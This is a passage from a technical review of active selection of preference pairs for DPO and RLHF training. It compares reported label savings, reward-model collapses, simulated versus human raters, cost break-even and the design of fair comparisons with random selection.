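The methods performed about equally after the first 128 labels, as expected, because every pair has a margin of zero before training begins. Entropy alone did little better than random selection, and adding it to the margin helped only on the reviews. Muldrew and colleagues therefore recommend using the margin alone.

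The combined rule did slightly better on the reviews with 512 labels than random selection with 768, a label saving of about a third. On the summaries, the margin rule with 384 labels beat random selection with 512, which implies a saving of at least a quarter. These estimates are rough, because most of the standard errors on the summaries were about one point and random selection barely improved between 256 and 512 labels. On the reviews, the margin rule's lead shrank from six points at 256 labels to two at 768.

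Muldrew and colleagues found that the model had confidently predicted the wrong winner for many of the selected pairs. Their training method may have made such mistakes common. In each round, they made 50 or 70 passes over a few hundred labeled pairs, which can make a model overconfident.

However, they also restarted training from the original model in every round, so all the corrections were equally strong at the start of each round, whichever pairs the rule had chosen. The gains may therefore come partly from not wasting labels on pairs of nearly identical responses, like pair H in the Fisher-information example. The margin rule avoids these pairs because their two responses usually have nearly identical implicit rewards.

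Restarting was not essential to the result. The margin rule again clearly beat random selection in a smaller, three-seed trial on the reviews, in which Muldrew and colleagues kept the same model throughout and took one training step per batch.

### The same idea with newer models

Oh and colleagues tested the combination of entropy and margin on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness data and from UltraFeedback, which covers general instruction following. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred responses in 10,000 examples.

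The simulated raters were an older, weak reward model based on DeBERTa; Skywork, a strong reward model with 8 billion parameters; Beaver, a reward model for safety; and three sizes of GPT-5. The rater that supplied the labels also judged how often the trained model's responses beat the starting model's. Random and active selection had the same labeling and training budgets.

Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of 27 combinations of model, task and rater. With the GPT-5 raters, it led in all six comparisons, by 3 to 19 points. On UltraFeedback with these raters, models trained on actively selected data won only 49% to 52% of comparisons with their starting versions, so they had hardly improved. Models trained on randomly selected data won 53% to 58%.

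Active selection also took about 20 times as long as random selection, with one cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model taking 181 seconds instead of 9. The extra time was spent generating and scoring candidates, which could still be worthwhile if human labels are expensive enough.

### Collapsed runs

Win rates can rise even when a model has been seriously damaged. Oh and colleagues also tested each model on seven standard benchmarks of general ability, and some of the models whose win rates rose scored much lower than before. When Gemma-2B was trained on Beaver's labels, its average response shrank from 206 characters to 4. By step 500, all 16 of its test responses were empty, yet Beaver preferred them to the starting model's responses more than 70% of the time. Beaver is a safety model, so it may have rated the empty responses well because they were harmless. When asked what naphthalene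 does, Llama-3.2-3B trained on DeBERTa's labels replied with a remark about an election.

On the harmlessness task, active selection seemed to protect Gemma-2B from such collapses. With Beaver's labels, the average benchmark score changed by −9.55 points under random selection and +0.06 under active selection. With DeBERTa's labels, the changes were −12.35 and −0.39 points, respectively. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may make training more stable in fragile settings, even if it doesn't make labels more useful.

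The evidence for this protection is weak because each average covers only three runs. For Gemma-2B with Beaver and random selection, the standard deviation was 15.9 points. One run that lost about 28 points and two that lost almost nothing would produce these figures. Active runs collapsed too, on UltraFeedback. Across all 27 combinations, the average fell by more than nine points in six with random selection and in three with active selection. If one bad run explains each of these drops, 6 of 81 random runs and 3 of 81 active runs collapsed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

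Active selection might also preserve general ability by changing the model less. With GPT-5-mini as the rater on harmlessness, active selection led to better benchmark scores for all three models but lower win rates. Smaller changes to the model would explain both results, but not the runs with DeBERTa, where actively trained models reached win rates of about 97% on harmlessness with little loss of ability. If smaller changes are the main cause, a lower learning rate might protect ability similarly without any selection, as it did for a while in Asghari and colleagues' online training.

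Collapses also make active selection look better in the overall count of win rates. Active selection had the higher win rate in six of the seven combinations where either method's benchmark average fell by more than nine points. In the other 20 combinations, random selection had the higher win rate 16 times, and active selection led by two points or less in the remaining four.

### Is every pair informative for a strong model?

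Oh and colleagues attribute their result to the strength of modern pretrained models. In their view, such a model has already learned most of what it needs, and DPO mainly adjusts its style. Almost any pair of the model's current responses can help with that, so random selection provides enough variety with almost no extra computation.

Active selection lost to random selection by more than ten points in five of the 20 combinations without a collapse. The two should have tied if all pairs were about equally informative, so the rule must have been choosing worse-than-average pairs. The strength of the pretrained model does not explain that.

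Liu and colleagues provide a better test because they ran Muldrew and colleagues' method on Pythia models of three sizes. It clearly beat online training on random pairs at 1 billion parameters but was about equal to it at 6.9 billion. This fits the idea that larger models gain less from selection, but Liu and colleagues' own ensemble-based method beat random pairs at all three sizes, so a better method could still help at 6.9 billion. Selection by ensemble variance also beat random pairs in Asghari and colleagues' experiments, which used a larger model than any Oh and colleagues tested.

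When Liu and colleagues replaced their reward-model rater with GPT-4o-mini, margin-based selection improved the model quickly at first, but random selection eventually overtook it. Model size can't explain this result either, because it occurred with the 1-billion-parameter model, the size at which the margin-based method had previously done best.

*ActiveDPO* reports a similar pattern. The margin rule did well on Gemma-2B but did worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B, where it had a good first round and then fell behind. According to the paper, large margins reveal confident mistakes early in training, but later they mostly belong to pairs the model already ranks correctly. The formula for the average correction predicts this loss of value.

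Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, tested another approach on Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B. Their method, DOTA, groups similar questions into clusters and uses the labels collected so far to find the clusters where the model makes the worst mistakes. It scores each labeled pair by

log π(rejected response | x) − log π(chosen response | x)

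This score is high when the model is much more likely to write the response that the rater rejected. DOTA then samples more questions from clusters with high average scores and adds a bonus for clusters it has rarely sampled. It can therefore target confident mistakes without assuming that confident predictions are likely to be wrong.

Using 30% of the questions in Anthropic's dataset in each round, DOTA beat random selection by 2.7 to 3.5 points on nine benchmarks. A rule based on implicit reward margins gained at most 0.5 points. Unlike Muldrew and colleagues' rule, this one selects pairs after they have been labeled. It keeps those in which the preferred response has the largest implicit reward margin over the other, so it selects pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

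Variety explains only part of DOTA's advantage. Taking the same number of questions from every cluster improved on random selection by only 0.1 to 0.4 points. Always choosing the cluster with the highest score helped more, but less than the full method. Because longer responses have lower probabilities, DOTA's score favors questions on which raters prefer the longer response, regardless of how much the model has to learn from them.

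Zhang and colleagues used a reward model as the rater, so their results may not carry over to human labels. Still, their experiments included one of the models and one of the datasets that Oh and colleagues used. In those experiments, random pairs were not the best training data available, even for a model with strong pretraining.

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one selection rule and no model larger than 7 billion parameters. They also used no ensemble, so their rule could not distinguish a lack of data from a difference in taste. The margin measures how far training has moved two responses apart, so a large one can reflect either a well-supported preference or an accident of training. DeltaUCB and double reverse Thompson sampling, the large-gap rules that did beat random selection for DPO, used both an ensemble and a more varied pool of responses.

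### Why the two studies disagree

Several differences between the studies could explain their results.

| | Muldrew and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 774 and 805 million parameters | 1.7 to 7 billion parameters |
| Tasks | Positive reviews, Reddit summaries | Harmlessness, helpfulness, instruction following |
| Labels per run | 512 or 768 | About 10,000 |
| Training | Restarts each round, 50 or 70 passes | Continuous, four updates per label |
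| Rater | GPT-4 | Reward models and GPT-5 |
| Comparison of win rates | At several points from 128 labels | After all 625 training steps |

The number of labels is probably the most important difference. Oh and colleagues ran 625 steps of 64 pairs and used every label four times, which implies about 10,000 labels per run. Muldrew and colleagues stopped before 800 labels, and the margin rule's lead on the reviews was shrinking by then. Liu and colleagues and *ActiveDPO* both report cases in which the margin rule started well and later fell behind. Oh and colleagues compared win rates at the end of training, so they could have missed a similar early advantage.

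The tasks may also matter. Writing a positive review mostly requires learning one preference, which a few pairs with a clear contrast in tone can teach. Helpfulness and harmlessness involve many preferences, so a rule that always chooses the pairs with the largest margins could leave most of those preferences uncovered. Neither the entropy score nor the margin accounts for how similar the selected pairs are to one another.

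Wibisono and colleagues also found that small models benefit more from pairs with large true reward gaps. This could have helped Muldrew and colleagues if their margins tracked real differences in quality, but the model was confidently wrong about many of the selected pairs, which suggests that the margins often did not.

Using the margin alone instead of the combined rule is unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies' results, since the combined rule did at least about as well in most of Muldrew and colleagues' tests. To separate the effects of model size and label count, researchers could train one of the newer models with the margin rule and compare it with random selection after every few hundred labels. If the margin rule led at 500 labels and trailed at 10,000, both studies' results could be correct for the part of training each measured.

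## Comparing the reported savings: labels, metrics and total cost

Differences like those between Muldrew et al. and Oh et al. affect comparisons among all the experiments on choosing preference pairs. The table lists the main experiments, starting with those that used human labels.

| Study | Selection score | Labels | Candidates | Baseline | Measure | Label saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
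| Gleave and Irving | Ensemble variance | Human | Fixed pool | Random | Reward-model accuracy | None found |
| Melo and colleagues | BALD and prompt diversity | Human | Fixed pool | Random | Log-likelihood of human choices | 33% on Reddit posts, 68% on news |
| Zhao and Jun | Interval half-width minus lead | Human | Fixed pool | Random and four other rules | Reward-model accuracy | Gain, no percentage |
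| Das and colleagues | Widest interval | Simulated | Fixed pool | Random | Reward-model accuracy | At least 87.5% |
| Shen and colleagues | D-optimal | Simulated | Generated | Random and other rules | Ranking of responses | Gain, no percentage |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Double Thompson sampling | Simulated | Generated | Two ordinary samples | Best-of-100 win rate | About 90% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | Thompson sampling and variance | Simulated | Generated | Online training on ordinary pairs | Win rate | 50% to 80% |
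| Asghari and colleagues | Ensemble variance | Simulated | Generated | Offline RLHF | Win rate | Over 90% |
| Melikidze and colleagues, DPO | Large predicted gap | Simulated | Generated | Random | Four benchmarks | At least 83% to 92% |
| Melikidze and colleagues, reward models | Large predicted gap | Simulated | Generated | Full dataset | RewardBench 2 | About a third |
| Muldrew and colleagues | Reward margin, with or without entropy | Simulated | Generated | Random | Win rate | A quarter to a third |
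| Oh and colleagues | Entropy and reward margin | Simulated | Generated | Random | Win rate | None found |

### Do simulated raters explain the largest savings?

Every saving above 68% was measured with simulated raters, but other studies with simulated raters found less. Oh and colleagues found no saving, and Muldrew and colleagues found one no larger than Melo and colleagues found with human labels.

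The table can't separate the effect of the rater from the effect of the candidates, because no study in it combined human labels with newly generated responses. Das and colleagues combined a simulated rater with a fixed pool and reported a large saving, but their rater's preferences depended only on positive sentiment.

The number of candidate pairs per label may matter as much as who supplies the label, because a rule with more pairs to choose from has a better chance of finding an unusually informative one. Gleave and Irving's rules chose each pair from 16 candidates, and Melo and colleagues' method eventually labeled a quarter of its pool. For each prompt, Asghari and colleagues' method chose from 120 pairs, Melikidze and colleagues' rules from 435, and Dwaracherla and colleagues' from 4,950.

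The measure of performance can also change the saving, even when the rater and candidates stay the same. Melikidze and colleagues' rules saved far more labels for DPO than for reward models. In Melo and colleagues' experiments, plain BALD beat random selection on news articles but not on Reddit posts. Because differences within single studies are this large, the gap between the human and simulated rows is weak evidence about raters.

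Existing data would allow a more direct test of why ensemble variance failed to beat random selection in Gleave and Irving's experiment. They trained an oracle labeler on their whole pool but used it only to check uncertainty estimates. Repeating the selection experiment with the oracle's labels would change only the labels and keep the pool fixed. If ensemble variance then beat random selection, something about the human labels probably caused the original failure.

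None of the studies in the table reports a label saving for a language model trained on human choices. Melo and colleagues leave to future work how their reward models affect language-model training, and Zhao and Jun call the same question open.

### The saving depends on the performance level

Suppose the accuracy of a reward model approaches 72% as labels accumulate, and that two methods have these learning curves, where n is the number of labels:

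random selection: accuracy = 72 − 12 (n/1,000)^(−0.5)

selective method: accuracy = 72 − 12 (n/1,000)^(−0.7)

Both reach 60% with 1,000 labels. After that, the selective method improves faster.

| Accuracy level | Labels needed, random | Labels needed, selective | Label saving | Selective method's lead when both have the random method's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 4,000 | 2,700 | 33% | 1.5 points |
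| 69% | 16,000 | 7,200 | 55% | 1.3 points |
| 70.5% | 64,000 | 19,500 | 70% | 0.8 points |

The same pair of curves gives a saving of 33% or 70%, depending on where along them it is measured. The saving grows even as the lead in accuracy shrinks, because random selection needs more and more labels to gain each extra fraction of a point. The last column matters to a developer who wants the best possible model for a fixed budget, while the saving matters to one who has to reach a set level of quality.

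Savings at high performance levels are also harder to measure. If random selection's accuracy were measured half a percentage point too low by chance, random selection would appear to need 144,000 labels to reach 70.5%, and the saving would look like 86% instead of 70%. Half a point is about the standard error of an accuracy measured on 8,300 test pairs. Using the same test pairs for both methods cancels some of this error, but differences between training runs add further error.

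Dwaracherla and colleagues also reported a smaller saving at lower performance levels. Which rule looks best can depend on the performance level, since infomax and D-optimal selection both did well with few labels but less well with many.

### Baselines, tuning and repeated runs

The saving Asghari and colleagues report over offline RLHF includes the benefit of online training. They put the gains in earlier research on active exploration at two- to fivefold, or savings of 50% to 80%.

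Melikidze and colleagues also tested a baseline called MaxMin, which has the judge score all 30 responses to a prompt and keeps the best and the worst. It improved the downstream mean by 0.111, compared with 0.127 for double reverse Thompson sampling, and the two did about equally well on RewardBench 2. Double reverse Thompson sampling needs scores for only two responses per prompt, so it uses 93% fewer judgments than MaxMin. Random selection also needs only two, so double reverse Thompson sampling can save judgments over random selection only by using fewer prompts.

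Some reported savings also don't count preference labels collected earlier. Melikidze and colleagues built their ensemble on Skywork-Reward-V2, a model trained on millions of preference pairs. Random selection needs no such model. Melo and colleagues used language models with no preference training, so their 33% saving does not depend on earlier preference labels.

Tuning can also favor selective methods, which have more settings to adjust. Dwaracherla and colleagues tried five regularization strengths and three numbers of training steps for every method. For the ensembles, they also tried three values of a setting that controls how widely the members disagree. Asghari and colleagues developed all four of their procedures by trial and error.

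Trying different settings is easy with a simulated rater but expensive with people, because each setting selects different pairs and so needs new labels. A method that saves 90% of labels saves nothing if the developer has to try ten settings from scratch. Melikidze and colleagues also found that the best settings for DPO differed from those for reward models, so a developer who wants one dataset for both may not get the reported result for either.

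The number of repeated runs limits how small a difference a study can detect. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, two methods with three runs each must differ by about 7 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The threshold falls to about 4.4 points with five runs each and 1.2 points with 50. Oh and colleagues used three runs per method. Gleave and Irving, Melo and colleagues, and Dwaracherla and colleagues each used five, and Zhao and Jun used 50. Asghari and colleagues do not report the variation between runs.

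Even Zhao and Jun's 50 runs don't capture every source of chance. Each run used a different split of the same human-labeled dataset, so a rater's mistake on a pair appeared in every run that used that pair. Relabeling the same pairs could have changed the results more than the new splits did.

### What simulated raters leave out

Simulated labels can have a realistic amount of noise overall. Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulated rater correctly predicted 75.5% of human choices in Anthropic's helpfulness data and 74.8% in its harmlessness data. Two of its labels for the same pair agreed 62% of the time, near the lower end of the 60% to 75% agreement that Melo and colleagues give for human labelers.

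The simulator draws each label independently from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so its errors on similar pairs tend to cancel out. Human errors may not, because raters can share a bias. For example, raters under time pressure favored summaries that copied the article. Suppose raters make a shared mistake on one pair in ten. Random selection would use 10% of its labels on these pairs, while a selection rule that picks them three times as often would use 30%. More labels with the same bias would only make the reward model more confident in the mistake.

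Other simulated raters differ from people in their own ways. When Melikidze and colleagues had their judge give whole-number scores, 14.7% of pairs tied, so they eliminated ties by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each. The averaged scores give a consistent winner even for pairs that a person might decide by guessing. In early experiments, labels from a reward model that scored higher than their judge on RewardBench 2 produced much worse language models, so a rater's benchmark score is a poor guide to how useful its labels will be.

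Simulated raters also don't get tired, and they take about as long on a difficult pair as on an easy one. A person's time is what the developer pays for, so the saving in hours can be much smaller than the saving in labels:

saving in hours = 1 − (1 − label saving) × (time per selected pair / time per random pair)

If selected pairs took 50% longer to label, cutting the number of labels by 33% would save no time, while cutting it by 90% would save 85% of the hours.

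None of the studies in the table measured whether people find selected pairs harder to compare, so the time ratio is unknown. It probably depends on the rule. Double Thompson sampling often selects two excellent responses, which should be hard to compare. The two large-gap rules select pairs such as a strong answer and an obviously poor one, which people should judge quickly.

Experiments on existing human labels include any extra disagreement that difficult pairs cause. But the people who gave those labels saw an ordinary mixture of pairs, and someone who labels only difficult ones all day might become slower or less careful. Asghari and colleagues expect comparisons to become too hard for people as AI responses grow more complex. They suggest that an AI system could explain why one response is better and a person could check the explanation.

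### Do pairs chosen by one model help another?

Developers replace their models often, so labels are worth more if they remain useful for the next one. Unlike random pairs, selected pairs reflect one particular model's uncertainty.

In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2019) had one model choose training examples for text classification and related tasks, then trained a different model on them. The second model did not consistently do better than it would have with a random sample. The benefit of selection also varied across models and tasks, so a developer can't find out which strategy works best without paying for the labels that selection was supposed to save.

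Melikidze and colleagues provide more encouraging evidence for preference pairs. Their ensemble used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the pairs it chose improved an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. This makes sense for their large-gap rules, because the difference between a good response and a poor one doesn't depend much on which model scores them. Rules that target an ensemble's uncertainty may transfer less well. Infomax did worse than random selection for DPO in the same experiments, but they didn't train a Qwen model on those pairs, so poor transfer is only one possible explanation.

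*ActiveDPO* gives a reason for caution, since two versions of Gemma-2B did best with different preference datasets. However, neither version used pairs that the other had chosen.

Melo and colleagues repeated their experiment with language models of 70 billion and 140 billion parameters. The label saving stayed between 31% and 33%, about the same as with 7 billion. This suggests that the benefit of their method persists in larger models, but they selected the pairs separately with each model. Training the 140-billion-parameter model on pairs selected with the 7-billion-parameter model would show whether a developer could select pairs with a small model and use the labels to train a larger one.

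### When selection pays for itself

Suppose random selection needs N pairs to reach the required performance, at a cost of p each for writing the responses and labeling them. A selective method needs n pairs at a cost of q each, which includes extra candidate responses, scoring and any additional rating time. It also has fixed costs F for engineering, tuning, retraining between rounds and delay. Selection is cheaper if

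N p > n q + F

so the break-even label saving is

1 − (p − F/N) / q

Geng and colleagues put the cost of the GPT-4o judgments in the standard preference dataset for Tülu 3 at about $10,000. Melikidze and colleagues report that the dataset has 272,000 prompts, so each AI-labeled pair cost about 4 cents. An expert label would cost $8.33 if the expert charged $100 an hour and took five minutes per comparison, the time that Gleave and Irving assume.

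The extra computation can be small. Oh and colleagues' selection rule added 172 seconds to each cycle of choosing a batch and updating the model. If a batch contains 64 pairs and a rented GPU costs $4 an hour, the extra time costs 0.3 cents per label. The table applies these figures to a job that would need 10,000 randomly selected pairs.

| | AI label | Expert label |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a random pair | $0.04 | $8.33 |
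| Cost of 10,000 random pairs | $400 | $83,300 |
| Left for fixed costs after a 33% label saving | $112 | $27,500 |
| Left for fixed costs after a 90% label saving | $357 | $75,000 |

On a job of this size, even a 90% saving on AI labels would barely pay for a few hours of an engineer's time, so selection isn't worth doing just to cut the labeling bill, though it might be if it produced a better model. With expert labels, a 33% saving could pay for several weeks of engineering.

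If the selected pairs were harder and experts took six minutes on each instead of five, the $27,500 would fall to $16,300. At seven and a half minutes per pair, nothing would be left.

Retraining and waiting between rounds can cost even more. After a 33% saving, the expert job needs 6,700 labels, or 105 rounds at Asghari and colleagues' batch size of 64. If each round cost $500 in retraining and waiting, the total would be $52,500, nearly twice the amount saved. Six large batches would cost only $3,000, but their selection scores would be more out of date, so the label saving would probably be smaller.

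When an AI labels the pairs, generating many candidates can use more computation than it saves in labeling. In Melikidze and colleagues' experiments, writing 30 responses to every prompt took about as much computation as judging them all, so writing or judging one response counts as roughly one unit. Random selection needs two responses and two judgments, or four units per prompt. A selective rule needs 30 responses and two judgments, or 32 units, so it must reduce the number of labels by 87.5% to match random selection's total computation.

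The reported label saving for DPO could mean either more or less total computation. Using 10,000 selected pairs instead of 60,000 random ones would take a third more computation, while using 5,000 would take a third less. Melikidze and colleagues acknowledge that their method mainly reduces labeling, not the cost of generating responses. When experts do the labeling, the 28 extra responses would usually cost very little compared with the expert's time.

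### What a fair test needs

A fair comparison with random selection would have to control for the following:

1. Both methods should use the same prompts, candidate responses, training procedure and update schedule, so that only the choice of pairs differs.
2. The baselines should include random selection with no repeated prompts.
3. Researchers should fix the settings in advance on a different dataset, or count every label they use for tuning and validation.
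4. A result for 10,000 labels should use only pairs chosen with the help of those 10,000. Melikidze and colleagues trained models on subsets of finished datasets, and if a subset included pairs chosen later in the process, a better-informed ensemble had chosen them.
5. The study should show whole learning curves and repeat the selection itself, since retraining on one selected dataset misses the variation between selections.
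6. A different rater should judge the final model, alongside tests of general ability, so that a collapse like those in Oh and colleagues' experiments doesn't count as an improvement.
7. Human raters should see selected and random pairs mixed together without knowing which is which, while the researchers record the time taken and have several people label some of the pairs.
8. Researchers should also train a model from another family on the selected pairs.

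Running such a test with people would be expensive. Testing two methods five times each, with 10,000 labels per run, would require 100,000 comparisons, or about 8,300 hours of labeling at five minutes per comparison.

A reusable pool of labeled pairs would be cheaper. Raters could compare every pair among ten responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which would take 45,000 labels and 3,750 hours. Researchers could then hide the labels and test any number of selection rules on real human choices, with 45 candidate pairs per prompt. The pool couldn't test online training, because its responses wouldn't change as the model improved. But researchers could use it to find out whether selection saves human labels when there are many pairs to choose from, which none of the studies in the table has measured.
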